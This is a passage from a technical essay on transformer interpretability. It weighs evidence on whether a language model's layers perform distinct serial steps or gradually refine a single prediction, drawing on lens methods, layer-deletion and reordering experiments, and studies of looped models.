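where D is a diagonal matrix that holds the slope of the non-linear function at each of B's neurons. If V is zero, B can't respond to anything that A's neurons computed. If V isn't zero, the link still has an effect only when A's neuron is active and B's neuron is in a range where it responds. A virtual weight therefore shows that a model could use a connection, and researchers need to run the model on real text to learn whether it does.

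Large virtual weights can even be mistakes. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* rewrites a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters as about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits. The largest weight from the token "IN" to the output favoured "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. The researchers attribute such weights to superposition, since all these connections share a stream of only 256 dimensions. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect on the output raised the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, by only 0.01 nats. The experiment covers a single tiny model, but it is a strong reason not to infer a sequence of steps from weights alone.

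### Training decides

The architecture allows serial computation. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) compares a transformer to a computer program without loops. Each layer sets some components of the residual stream and can read those set by earlier layers, as happens in the induction circuit.

Layers can also work in parallel. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, draw two layers as "almost parallel branches", with one extra connection through which the earlier layer can influence the later one. Training can leave that connection almost unused, in which case neurons in both layers could build the same feature together.

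Both arrangements fit the same update rule, so training determines which one a model uses, and trained models contain both. Mudarisov and colleagues scored each layer by how much its MLP's output changed when the MLP read the stream from before attention instead of after it. In GPT-2-large, a 36-layer model, they ran attention and MLP in parallel in 18 low-scoring layers, and the loss rose by 0.02. Doing the same in four high-scoring layers raised it by 0.29. In Mistral-7B, the rise was 0.009 for eight low-scoring layers and 0.71 for four high-scoring ones. The layers within each model have the same design, so these differences come from training.

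Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested whether whole layers in Llama 3.1 70B depend on each other. They removed one layer's contribution from the input of a later layer and measured how much the later layer's output changed. Few pairs of layers were strongly linked, and the linked layers weren't always close together. In a second experiment, they skipped a layer and let the change spread through the rest of the model. Skipping a layer in the first half often changed what later layers computed. Layers in the second half depended little on each other, though they still mattered for the prediction.

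Csordás and colleagues used only ten school maths problems in their tests. For each pair of layers, they recorded the largest effect at any token, so a dependence that appeared at just one token in these problems should still have shown up. Other texts could still involve different dependences between layers. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) found that the order of layers matters more for maths and reasoning than for semantic tasks.

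## Predictions that improve a little at every layer

Many layers might tolerate reordering because they all work on the same estimate. In this view, which researchers call iterative refinement, each layer slightly improves a guess already in the residual stream and has no separate task. For the Dallas prompt, the stream might point weakly towards Austin a third of the way through the layers and more strongly two thirds of the way through, without ever containing Texas as a completed intermediate result that later layers use to find the capital.

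### Groups of blocks in image networks

The idea comes from work on image classifiers. In *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) suggested that consecutive blocks of a residual network estimate the same features. In their account, the first block in a group makes a rough estimate, and the others reduce its error. A new level of representation begins only where the network changes the size of its running state, for instance by shrinking the image. Researchers had usually assumed that each layer of a deep network computes a new and more abstract set of features from the previous layer's output, but that is hard to reconcile with how well residual networks work after a block is removed.

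Write a_k for the value of a feature after block k, and A for the value towards which the group is converging. The condition is

E[a_k − A] = 0

where E is the average over many images. Single estimates can be wrong, but they shouldn't lean to one side. Greff and colleagues checked this on 5,000 images in a 50-layer network with four groups of blocks. The average error was close to zero in the first three groups, while the last group underestimated its features. The spread of the errors shrank from block to block within each group.

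The first result is weak evidence. If the condition holds for two successive blocks, it implies only that the second block's additions average to zero, which could also be true of a block that wrote something entirely new. The shrinking spread is better evidence, although any running sum tends to get closer to its total as terms are added.

Refinement was originally a claim about which layers belong to the same step, and it allowed for several steps. A transformer's residual stream has the same width at every layer, so no change in width marks where one step might end and another begin. Researchers have to find any boundaries by experiment.

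### Why training favours small improvements

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave a mathematical reason to expect refinement. Let loss(h) be the prediction error if the network's output classifier read the state h directly, and let F(h) be a block's update. If the update is small,

loss(h + F(h)) ≈ loss(h) + F(h) · g(h)

where g(h) is the gradient of the loss, with one entry for each entry of h. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. With a gradient of (2, −1) and an update of (−0.1, 0.1), the product is −0.3, so the loss falls by about 0.3. Applying the approximation at every layer gives

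loss(h_L) ≈ loss(h_0) + f_1(h_0) · g(h_0) + … + f_L(h_(L-1)) · g(h_(L-1))

Training lowers the left side, so it favours updates that point against the gradient. Each layer then does something like a training step, except that it changes the running state instead of the weights.

But training lowers the whole sum and doesn't require every term to be negative. An early layer can write something that doesn't reduce the loss by itself, as long as a later layer uses it to reduce the loss a lot. In the serial version of the three-entry Dallas example, layer A writes Texas and layer B computes Austin from it. If the classifier reads only the Austin entry, A's product with the gradient is zero and the whole improvement appears to come from B, even though B couldn't have computed Austin without A's output.

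Researchers can also trace the gradient back through the later layers, as in training, so that it includes A's effect on B. Suppose the loss in the same example is minus the final Austin entry. The cosine similarity between an update and the gradient is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so it ranges from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (right angles) to 1 (same direction). It is about −0.58 for layer A and −0.71 for layer B. With this gradient, even a strict two-step mechanism's updates point against the gradient at every layer.

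Jastrzębski and colleagues measured this cosine in residual networks trained on small photographs. It was negative for every block, and more negative for later ones. But in two of their four designs, the first few blocks changed the state by up to twice its original length, and the later blocks changed it much less. They concluded that early blocks mainly build new representations and later blocks mainly refine them.

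Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues repeated the measurement on Pythia 6.9B, an open language model with 32 layers, in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). At every layer, the cosine was negative at least 95% of the time. Its magnitude never exceeded 0.05, but this was still far more than chance would produce. For random vectors with the same number of entries, about 8.4 million, 95% of the cosines were above −0.0006.

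The layers of this model tended to push towards a better prediction. But a cosine of −0.05 means that the part of the update along the gradient accounts for only 0.25% of its squared length. To a first approximation, the rest has no effect on the loss. It might be noise, or an intermediate result like Texas, which matters only once a later layer uses it in a way that the approximation misses.

### Reading a prediction before the last layer

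To watch a prediction form, researchers need to turn an intermediate state into probabilities for the next token. The blogger nostalgebraist proposed the logit lens for this in 2020. It applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix W_U to the stream after layer l:

LogitLens(h_l) = W_U Norm(h_l)

A layer's prediction is the output the model would give if all the later layers added nothing. Belrose and colleagues recount that in GPT-2 these predictions moved fairly steadily towards the final answer.

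In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) applied the same kind of reading to a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. In the bottom few layers, the top token already matched the model's final choice in roughly a third of cases, and the share rose quickly from layer 10. An MLP's output usually left the top token unchanged. When the top token did change, the new one was rarely the token ranked first in the MLP's output, and more often a compromise that ranked first in neither that output nor the stream.

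These results fit refinement, but Geva and colleagues also found signs of larger changes. They examined 100 cases in which the last MLP changed the top token, and in 66 of them the new token was unrelated in meaning to the old one, as when "people" became "same". They also asked graduate students to look for patterns in the texts that most strongly activated each of 160 neurons. In layers 1 to 9 the texts mostly shared surface features, such as the same last word, while in layers 10 to 16 they more often shared a topic or context. Layers at different depths can therefore do different kinds of work while the prediction improves gradually.

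The logit lens is reliable only if all layers represent tokens in the same way, an assumption that Geva and colleagues themselves called naive. Belrose and colleagues found that in two models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens often ranked the current input token first in more than half the layers, even though that token was not a plausible continuation. They also found that in GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average distribution over tokens differed from the final layer's by about 4 to 5 bits at most depths. By the same measure, the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared differed by only 0.0068 bits.

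They traced the failures to two causes. Later layers may add a vector that isn't zero on average, and the logit lens leaves it out. The directions that represent a given piece of information can also drift from layer to layer. Their tuned lens corrects for both with a matrix A_l and a vector b_l for each layer:

TunedLens(h_l) = LogitLens(A_l h_l + b_l)

Belrose and colleagues trained A_l and b_l to bring the lens's output as close as possible to the model's final probabilities, without changing the model. The tuned lens predicted text much better than the logit lens at every depth they tested in the Pythia models. To check whether the lens used the same information as the model, they erased directions from the stream one at a time. Directions with more influence on the lens's output generally had more influence on the model's output too, with a rank correlation of 0.89 at layer 18 of Pythia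 410M. But even the directions with the least influence on the lens had some effect on the model's output, so the lens missed part of what the later layers used.

### What a lens can miss or add

In the serial Dallas example, a logit lens that reads only the Austin entry shows nothing after layer A, even though that layer does half the computation. The same could happen in a real model whenever a layer writes an intermediate result in directions that the unembedding barely reads.

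A tuned lens can make the opposite error. It is trained to predict the model's final output, and information about Texas helps predict "Austin". The matrix A_l could therefore learn to turn the Texas direction into the Austin direction, and the lens would give "Austin" at a layer where the model had not yet looked up the capital. The same matrix is used for every text at that layer, which limits how many such links it can learn, but researchers can't assume it has learned none.

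*Is One Layer Enough?* (Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026) found a large gap between two such readings in transformers for tabular data, which receive a table of labelled examples and predict the labels of new rows. A model's original decoder made poor predictions when applied to the early layers, but decoders trained separately for each layer made good predictions even from the early ones. The early layers already held useful information, but in a form the original decoder couldn't use. The later layers might therefore have been converting that information into a usable form rather than working out a better answer.

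### Early guesses and later corrections

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, used the tuned lens to follow predictions through four language models, including Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, and describe the process as guessing and then refining. After Pythia's first layer, the ten most common tokens, such as "the", made up more than 75% of the top predictions, compared with about a third after the last layer. Almost 80% of these early guesses had changed by the last layer. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the first layers produce common words because they have gathered too little context for better predictions.

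The kind of word also made a difference. Determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so nearer layer 20. When Pythia correctly recalled a fact whose answer was three tokens long, the first token emerged around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Later tokens are easier to predict once the earlier ones are in the text, as "City" is after "New York". So at a layer halfway up, the answer could still be unformed at one position but already formed at the next.

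It is less clear how much the early guesses reveal about the model. The logit lens shows the opposite pattern, with rare tokens dominating the early layers. Gupta and colleagues reasonably distrust it there, but a tuned lens could also favour common tokens because it can extract little else from an early layer. They tested for bias by training a lens in which "the" counted a thousand times less than usual. "The" was still the second most frequent top prediction in early layers, so its frequency in the lens's training probably doesn't explain the result. In a weaker check, the lens gave each token about the same average probability as the final layer did. A lens that ignored its input and always gave the model's average output would also pass that check.

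An early guess also doesn't show that later layers build on it. The model may reach "Austin" from information about Dallas and capitals that was in the residual stream all along, without using the early guess "the".

Some of their strongest evidence points to two phases and doesn't depend on the lens. On multiple-choice questions, the tuned lens suggested that the models first brought the valid options, such as A, B, C and D, to the top ranks and then chose among them. The researchers checked this with activation patching. They took the stream at the answer position from a question about whether a text was positive or negative, and copied it into the same layer while the model answered a multiple-choice question. Pythia still answered with one of the four letters when they did this in early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in later layers.

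So by some depth the residual stream at that position had fixed which kind of answer the model would give. The tuned lens predicted the depth of this switch well in three of the four models. It failed for Llama 3 8B, where "neutral" stayed among the top tokens though it wasn't one of the options. The switch looks more like a boundary between two steps than like steady improvement, even though the study describes depth as refinement.

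### The path through the layers

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, studied the residual stream directly, without turning it into tokens. They treated it as a dynamical system, with layer number as time, and found that its individual entries changed continuously from layer to layer. This fits refinement, but some continuity is likely whatever the layers compute, because each layer adds its output to the stream.

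Their other results fit less well with gradual refinement. The stream's activations accelerated with depth, whereas a process settling on an answer might be expected to take smaller and smaller steps. They also found attractor-like behaviour, in which nearby states are drawn towards a common path or region, in the lower layers but not near the output. Neither result rules out refinement. Layer normalisation rescales the stream, so a larger step doesn't always mean a larger change in the prediction.

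*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) contrasts layers that build increasingly abstract representations with layers that make incremental updates. It compares language models of different depths and finds that the part of the loss that depends on depth is roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. The squared error of an average of independent estimates is also inversely proportional to the number of estimates, so we might expect this pattern if many similar layers improved one estimate. But a model's loss is an average over a huge number of tokens, so a small share of tokens that need two distinct steps would hardly affect the trend.

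### Running the same layer again

If layers repeat one operation, running one layer several times should have much the same effect as running several layers. Jastrzębski and colleagues hold that true iteration requires applying the same function each time. They ran the last block of a trained 110-layer network 20 extra times, scaling down its output to keep the activations from exploding. Accuracy rose from 43% to 53% on the roughly 51 test images whose classification was close to flipping, but loss on the whole test set got worse.

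They also trained a version in which most blocks within each group shared their weights. This version performed badly until they gave each repetition its own normalisation. Its test error was then 6.62%, compared with 6.13% for the ordinary network, which had about three times as many parameters. Repeating the same block could therefore replace most, but not quite all, of what the separate blocks did.

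Balef and colleagues got a closer match with tabular models. They trained a small model with six layers, another with one layer, and a third with one layer that ran up to six times. The looped model performed almost identically to the six-layer one, while the one-layer model without looping did clearly worse. Repeating certain layers also slightly improved some larger existing models. However, swapping layers generally hurt performance, and the researchers identified several overlapping phases of inference. They conclude that depth in these models mainly allows repeated computation.

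This may not carry over to language models. The tabular models learn mostly from synthetic tables and make predictions using the examples in their input, so they don't need to store facts such as which state contains Dallas. Balef and colleagues also cite earlier work on language models in which repeating a single layer severely damaged performance.

A looped layer can work through a series of steps as well as refine a single estimate, so a successful loop doesn't show that the computation lacks steps. For example, one layer could add ReLU(u) to the Texas entry v and ReLU(v) to the Austin entry w, reading both values from its input state. Starting from (1, 0, 0), the first run gives (1, 1, 0), and the second gives (1, 2, 1). The weights are the same both times, but the Austin entry can't change until the second run because it depends on the Texas entry written by the first.

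### An experiment that could separate refinement from stages

A smooth rise in the probability of the right answer fits both accounts. While a model is finding Texas, other parts of it may be working out that the next word is a place name, which already makes "Austin" more likely. Averaging also hides jumps. If the model finds the capital at layer 12 on one prompt and at layer 19 on another, the average over a thousand prompts will climb gradually even though the curve for each prompt jumps.

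A more telling experiment would change the intermediate result, leave the current estimate of the answer alone, and watch what the later layers add. After layer l, a researcher could replace Texas with California in the stream without changing how far it points towards Austin or Sacramento. For each later layer m, the effect would be

D(l, m) = s · [update of layer m in the changed run − update of layer m in the original run]

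where s is a direction that favours Sacramento over Austin. If the later layers only improve the existing estimate of the answer, D should stay near zero and the model should keep moving towards Austin. If they compute the capital from the state, their updates should turn towards Sacramento.

The pattern of D across layers would also help locate the step. If the boundary were sharp, only a few neighbouring layers would respond, and changing the state after them would have no effect. If Texas and Austin grew together, many layers would respond, and the effect would fade gradually as the change was made at later layers. The researcher would have to keep California in place at each later layer, since attention could otherwise draw on "Dallas" and restore Texas. The researcher would also have to confirm that the model uses the altered direction, because changing an unused one would leave D near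 zero under either account.

The reverse experiment would plant a wrong estimate of the answer, such as Sacramento, and leave Texas unchanged. What later layers add should then change if they build on the estimate they receive, but they should keep adding Austin if they work only from Texas. Gupta and colleagues' patching experiment can't distinguish these cases because it copied the whole stream at the answer position, replacing the set of options and the current estimate together.

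## Removing and swapping layers, and the groups this reveals

Most experiments on whole layers involve cruder changes than these. Researchers delete a layer, or run the layers in a different order, and measure how much worse the model becomes. Several teams have used the results to sort the layers into three or four groups that do different kinds of work. An earlier attempt to find an order of stages like this used probes.

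### The order of linguistic information in BERT

Language software used to work as a pipeline of programs. One labelled words as nouns, verbs and so on, a second used the labels to parse the sentence, and later ones identified names and worked out who did what to whom. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) looked for the same order in the layers of BERT, a transformer that reads a sentence in both directions at once and is trained to fill in hidden words.

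They kept BERT's weights fixed and trained probes on eight tasks. Each probe read a weighted average of the states at all layers,

s_0 h_0 + s_1 h_1 + … + s_L h_L

and learned the weights s_l, which add up to one. A large weight suggests that the state after that layer was useful for the task. For a second measure, the researchers gave one probe only the embedding, another the embedding and layer 1, and so on, and recorded how much each new layer improved the score.

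In the 24-layer BERT-large, both measures gave the traditional order: parts of speech, phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). But the two measures gave quite different depths. For many tasks the score improved most in layers 1 to 7, while the largest weights were in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues suggest that shallow statistics could be enough for the probes to get many easy cases right in early layers, while hard cases needed more layers. The syntactic tasks relied mostly on a few layers, but for two of the semantic tasks the weights were spread almost evenly across the network. The order therefore compares averages taken over wide, overlapping ranges of layers.

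Single sentences could also depart from the usual order, in which the type of name comes before the semantic role. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes on a 12-layer BERT first labelled Toronto as a place. According to the layer numbers Tenney and colleagues give, the probes' labels had settled by layer 2 or 3 on Toronto as the thing being smoked, but changed its type to an organisation, the sports team, only between layers 3 and 7. Probes can't establish whether BERT used the role to correct the type.

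*Amnesic Probing* (2020) comes closer to testing whether BERT uses a linguistic property. It removes the property from the model's vectors at one layer and measures how well the model still predicts words. Parts of speech could be read from every layer with over 80% accuracy, but removing them hurt prediction most at layer 11 when BERT could see the words, and at layer 3 when the words were hidden. The results for named entities agreed better with the pipeline, because removal hurt most in the last layers, lowering accuracy by 31 percentage points at layer 11. One reason for caution is that later layers can restore some of the removed information, and few layers are left to do so when the removal is near the top.

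*Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (Niu, Lu and Penn, 2022) re-examined the earlier probing results and found no conclusive support for a pipeline-like separation of layers. Its own probe, which also took account of token position, random seed and the round of training, found regularities stronger than those linked to depth. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found roughly the traditional order in a Dutch and a multilingual BERT, but the order looked less neat when part-of-speech tagging was examined more closely. I would therefore be cautious about reading the pipeline as more than a tendency, even in the model where Tenney and colleagues found it.

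### Deleting a layer or swapping two neighbours

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested four GPT-2 models with 12 to 48 layers and four Pythia models with 24 or 32. In one experiment they deleted a layer, so the residual stream passed unchanged to the next one. In the other they swapped two neighbouring layers. They did this for every layer and every neighbouring pair, without retraining, on a million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text.

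Deleting or swapping layers away from the ends of the stack left the model's top prediction unchanged for 72–95% of tokens. Models with more layers were more robust to these changes. Among the middle layers, swapping two neighbours did less damage than deleting one, which Lad and colleagues take as evidence that some operations can happen in either order.

That last result is weaker evidence than it seems. When the updates are small, we should expect swaps to do less damage than deletions, even if the second layer uses some of the first layer's update. This is because the effect of a swap shrinks with the square of the updates' size, while the effect of a deletion shrinks only in proportion to it.

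Deleting or swapping the first layer ruined the model's predictions, spreading probability over many tokens instead of concentrating it on one wrong answer. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding. This is easiest to see in Pythia, where each layer's attention and MLP run in parallel, so the first MLP receives only the current token. All later layers were trained on a stream that already contained the first layer's output, and without it they receive inputs unlike any in training.

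Swapping the last two layers was just as harmful in Pythia but left most of GPT-2's predictions unchanged. GPT-2's developers trained it with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and probably encourages redundancy. Its layers also have fewer parameters, so deleting one removes less. Lad and colleagues couldn't tell which difference was responsible. Either way, how much deleting a layer harms a model depends on how developers trained it as well as on what the layer does.

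### Four proposed stages

Based on these results and several other measurements, Lad and colleagues propose that language models pass through four stages. The first, which they call *detokenization*, takes place in the early layers. Tokenizers often split a long word or a name into several tokens, and these layers recombine them. Attention heads in the early layers put more weight on the five preceding tokens than heads in later layers do. The researchers also built a set of 16-token texts in which the last four tokens formed one word, and found a head in an early layer of Pythia 2.8B that moved information from the word's earlier tokens to its last one.

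That head is good evidence for this kind of work, but it is only a small part of one layer. The stage's other sign, extreme sensitivity to deletion, is less specific, because any layer would be sensitive if all the others relied on its output, whether or not it joined tokens.

In the second stage, *feature engineering*, the model builds features that could help it predict the next token or later ones. Lad and colleagues place the recall of facts here. Probes improve quickly over these layers. For example, a probe for the meaning of a word in its context became more accurate up to about the middle of the stack and then got worse. Activation patching also has large effects in these layers. By contrast, the logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction, but it can miss intermediate results.

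*Prediction ensembling* begins around halfway through the layers. The model converts features into predictions, and the logit lens's predictions quickly approach the final output. To find the neurons involved, the researchers multiplied each neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix, which gives the neuron's direct effect on every token's logit. A "prediction neuron" strongly raises the logits of a small set of tokens. These neurons appeared around the midpoint and were most common about 85% of the way through.

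The name of this stage comes from the idea that the model predicts the next token by combining the outputs of many neurons. Lad and colleagues tested this by training probes to predict whether the ending "-ing" came next, using 32 prediction and suppression neurons singly or in groups. The groups did better than any single neuron, and some did better than the model. I don't find this very persuasive, because a classifier usually improves when it gets more useful inputs, and the model may not combine the neurons in the way the probe does.

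In the last stage, *residual sharpening*, "suppression neurons" outnumber prediction neurons. Suppression neurons lower the logits of particular tokens, and may also remove features the model no longer needs. The MLPs write their largest outputs in these final layers. In some Pythia models, however, the last layers made the prediction less certain instead of sharpening it, which suggests that they were correcting overconfidence.

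Comparing an MLP's output before and after a swap gives one of the better arguments for a real change near the middle. In the second-stage layers of Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL, an MLP moved one place earlier produced something closer to the usual output of the MLP it had displaced than to its own usual output. We would expect this if neighbouring layers refine the same features and respond to whatever is still missing. In the third-stage layers, the MLPs' output stayed much the same when they moved and had little in common with their neighbours' output, so these MLPs seemed more specialised.

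Other signatures vary from model to model. In Microsoft's Phi models, nearly 15% of the neurons in a layer were prediction neurons, several times the share in GPT-2 or Pythia. Attention generally contributes less than the MLPs in later layers, but in GPT-2 its contribution rises again at the very end. Lad and colleagues say that the borders between stages are fuzzy, that several stages can happen at once, and that models probably process particular kinds of token differently.

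### Rearranging the middle of the stack

*Transformer Layers as Painters* makes larger changes. It mainly studies Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers, and BERT-large, which has 24. The researchers measured the cosine similarity between the states after different layers and found three groups of layers: a few at the beginning, one or two at the end, and a large middle group whose states all resembled one another. They then changed a growing number of middle layers and left the outer ones alone.

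Skipping more middle layers gradually lowered scores on most benchmarks. Running those layers in reverse order did less damage than skipping them, and running them in random order did less still. The layers could therefore contribute something useful even when run out of order. Random order may do less damage than reverse order because it keeps some pairs of layers in their original order, while reversal flips every pair.

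Replacing the middle layers with copies of the one at the centre did by far the most damage, and scores soon fell to the level of guessing. The researchers found that the repeated layer pushed the stream away from the states the later layers normally receive. Copying one layer would have made no difference if the middle layers all computed the same function, so the experiment rules out that simple form of repetition. It doesn't rule out refinement, because each layer could add a different small correction to the same estimate.

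They also ran the middle layers in parallel, giving all of them the same input and averaging the results. Scores fell gradually on every benchmark except GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Across the benchmarks as a whole, running the layers in parallel did less harm than skipping them but, surprisingly, more than reversing their order. The averaging may be part of the reason. If each layer's output includes the stream it received, then averaging the outputs of M layers gives

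x + [f_1(x) + f_2(x) + … + f_M(x)] / M

so with ten layers in parallel, each one contributes only a tenth of its usual amount. The experiment changes the size of the updates as well as removing the dependence between layers.

The same problem affects the most interesting result, which is that feeding the average back through the parallel layers three times improved the scores. The best number of rounds was roughly proportional to the number of layers. Later rounds may help because they let each layer use what the others had written, which would mean that the layers normally depend on each other. But extra rounds also restore the size of the updates, and that alone could explain the proportionality. Adding up the layers' contributions instead of averaging them would help separate the two explanations.

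The effects were largest on GSM8K and on ARC, a set of science exam questions, and smaller on tests of common sense. In one example, the parallel version of Llama2-7B set up a shopping problem correctly but calculated that three items at $42 cost $142. The researchers suggest that arithmetic depends especially on layer order. Mistral-7B behaved much like Llama2-7B. Pythia-6.9B's performance fell more when its layers were changed, particularly when they were reordered, so it is hard to give a single answer for all transformers.

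### How many layers a model can lose

Developers can remove layers to make a model faster. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) removes blocks of consecutive layers from several open language models and then briefly fine-tunes what is left. Scores on question-answering benchmarks hardly fell until a large share of the layers was gone, up to half in some models. But fine-tuning can train the remaining layers to do some of the missing work, so good scores after pruning don't show that the deleted layers did nothing in the original model.

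In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, fine-tuning improved Llama2-7B's performance on ARC when the researchers had skipped fewer than 30% of the layers, but worsened it when they had skipped more.

If later layers did new kinds of work, a deeper model should contain some steps that a shallower one lacks. Csordás and colleagues looked for such steps by training linear maps from the residual stream of a shallow model to that of a deeper one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so layer 10 of a 20-layer model would correspond to about layer 20 of a 40-layer one. This suggests that the deeper model spreads similar computations over more layers. The 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT also handled each linguistic task at a similar relative depth.

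The result makes it unlikely that most of the added layers introduce new stages, though a linear map could miss a small but important addition. If the deeper model performed one extra lookup on one prompt in a hundred, the rest of the stream might match almost as well as before.

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found unused depth in Qwen2.5 models even after training on reasoning. It compared models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters in three versions: the base model, one trained to follow instructions, and one trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Models of the same size had the same architecture, which makes the comparison fair. The unused depth appeared across sizes, kinds of training and levels of task difficulty. The study measured depth use with the logit lens and the cosine similarity between a layer's update and the residual stream,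 and it calls for better-validated measures.

*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) tests whether a single number for a whole model can predict how many layers the model can lose. Among eight models, those with a lower effective depth relative to their number of layers could lose more layers before their predictions got much worse. The researchers call this relation suggestive, and it was less robust when they counted the skipped layers as a share of the total. Their measure did worse than an existing score for single layers at choosing which layers to skip.

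### Mixing, compression and refinement

Another way to divide the layers into stages is by their attention patterns. In many language models, heads in the middle layers put most of their attention weight on one token, usually the first, which researchers call an attention sink. The sink has little to do with the meaning of the text, so a head that attends to it moves little information between the other positions. The sink token's residual stream also develops enormous values in a few entries, which are known as massive activations.

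*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) shows that these two effects appear at the same depth as a third, in which the states at all positions seem to collapse towards a single direction. It therefore proposes three stages. Early layers *mix* information broadly across positions, middle layers *compress* it and limit further mixing, and late layers *refine* the state at each position for the next prediction. The massive activations appear when the middle stage begins and disappear when it ends. The middle layers give the best representations for tasks such as comparing or classifying texts, while text generation benefits from the full depth.

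The study proves that one very long vector is enough to produce the collapse. Suppose there are 100 tokens with states at right angles to each other, 99 of length 1 and one of length 100. The long vector then accounts for

100² / (100² + 99) ≈ 99%

of the total squared length, so almost all the variation seems to lie in one direction. Yet the other 99 states are still as different from each other as before. The measured compression can therefore come from a single token, and on its own it doesn't show that the model has condensed what it knows about the text.

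Another way of counting dimensions gives a peak in the middle layers where this one gives a valley. Bau Lab describes work by Emily Cheng and colleagues, who estimated how many dimensions the states of five language models occupy. The number was around ten, far below the 4,096 available, and it peaked in the middle layers. The peak was missing in untrained models and on random text. Near the peak, probes found syntax and meaning more easily and surface features less easily. The two methods measure different things, so their results needn't conflict, but "compression" is a poor general description of what happens in a transformer's middle layers.

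Compression may not be necessary. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) finds all three stages in a standard transformer, but no clear compression in models with gated attention, which can scale down a head's output directly. Those models also have much weaker attention sinks, probably because a standard model uses the sink to keep a head from adding unwanted information, and a gate does this more simply. Compression therefore looks more like a by-product of how attention works than a step in understanding text.

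Looped models give a further test, because they run the same block of layers several times. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, studied four of them, mainly on 256 problems from GSM8K. They measured how widely attention spreads with a score that averages, over positions i from 2 onwards,

H_i / log(i)

where H_i is the entropy of the attention weights at position i. The score is 0 if all the weight falls on one token and 1 if it is even across all i tokens.

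The pattern of mixing repeated in every loop. In Ouro, a model trained with loops from the start, one pass through the looped block resembled the whole depth of an ordinary Llama model. In a Llama model converted to use loops, the layers before and after the looped block handled the first and last stages, while the block repeated the middle ones. A third model, Huginn, matched no ordinary model that Blayney and colleagues examined. They attribute this to its repeated normalisation of the stream, which prevents massive activations. None of this requires compression, which the looped models didn't show consistently.

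These repeated patterns are hard to treat as steps towards an answer, because in three of the four models the stream soon settled into a fixed cycle, and each further loop returned it almost exactly to where that loop began. The layers kept mixing in the same characteristic way during those loops but produced nothing new. A layer can therefore have a stable, recognisable role without moving the computation forward.

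### When later layers make up for a missing one

Deleting a layer may have little effect because later layers take over its function, which researchers call self-repair. Lad and colleagues cite evidence of self-repair and see it as a sign that models contain parallel routes to the same result.

Deleting one layer at a time can mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose the stream has one entry, w, for Austin, which starts at 0. Layer A adds 1 to w, and layer B then adds ReLU(1 − w), the amount needed to bring w up to 1. In the normal run, A raises w to 1 and B adds nothing, so deleting B changes nothing. If A is deleted, B adds 1 and w still ends at 1. A researcher who tested only these single deletions would conclude that neither layer mattered, although deleting both leaves w at 0.

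Layer B also depends on layer A in this example, because it reads w to decide how much to add. Removing A does not reveal that dependence in the final answer, but swapping the layers does, because B would then add 1 first and A would add another 1, leaving w at 2. Researchers can detect compensation by deleting layers in pairs or by recording how later layers' outputs change. Csordás and colleagues took the second approach when they skipped one layer and measured its effect on later ones.

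Layer normalisation can compensate for a deleted layer even if no layer has learned to do so. If the deleted layer normally adds a large vector, the residual stream vector is shorter without it, so normalisation makes every other contribution larger. This might preserve the top prediction even though nothing has replaced the lost information.

Even if another layer can compensate for a deleted one, the case against treating single layers as stages still holds, because the deleted layer isn't uniquely responsible for its work. But because of compensation, we can't conclude that the rest of the model doesn't use a layer just because we can delete it.

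### What an average can hide

Most tokens in ordinary text are fairly easy to predict. If 2% of tokens needed two lookups in sequence, and deleting a certain layer ruined the predictions for all of these but no others, the altered model would still agree with the original on 98% of tokens. That is higher than the best figure Lad and colleagues report, even though the deletion would have destroyed the one ability we wanted to study.

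Small changes per token also add up over a long answer. If a model makes the same choice as before on 95% of tokens, and the changes are independent, the chance of getting 20 tokens in a row unchanged is

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

This estimate is crude because different wording can still express the right answer. But it is a reason to be careful with GSM8K, where a model has to write out a solution and one mistake can make the answer wrong. Maths scores might fall faster than others because the answers are longer, even if the layers are no more dependent on each other in maths than in other tasks. The steep fall in ARC scores partly answers this objection, since ARC uses multiple-choice questions.

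*Transformer Layers as Painters* describes earlier work by Kim and colleagues, in which pruning layers made models worse at factual questions and long responses. Retraining didn't fully restore either ability. So although the deleted layers had looked redundant by general measures, they contained something that these tasks needed.

A better experiment would group the test questions by the number of steps they seem to need, match the groups for length and difficulty, and compare how much deleting or reordering layers affects each group. If reordering hurt two-step questions much more than equally hard one-step questions, that would be evidence that some steps depend on the results of earlier ones within a single pass.

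### Whether the groups are stages

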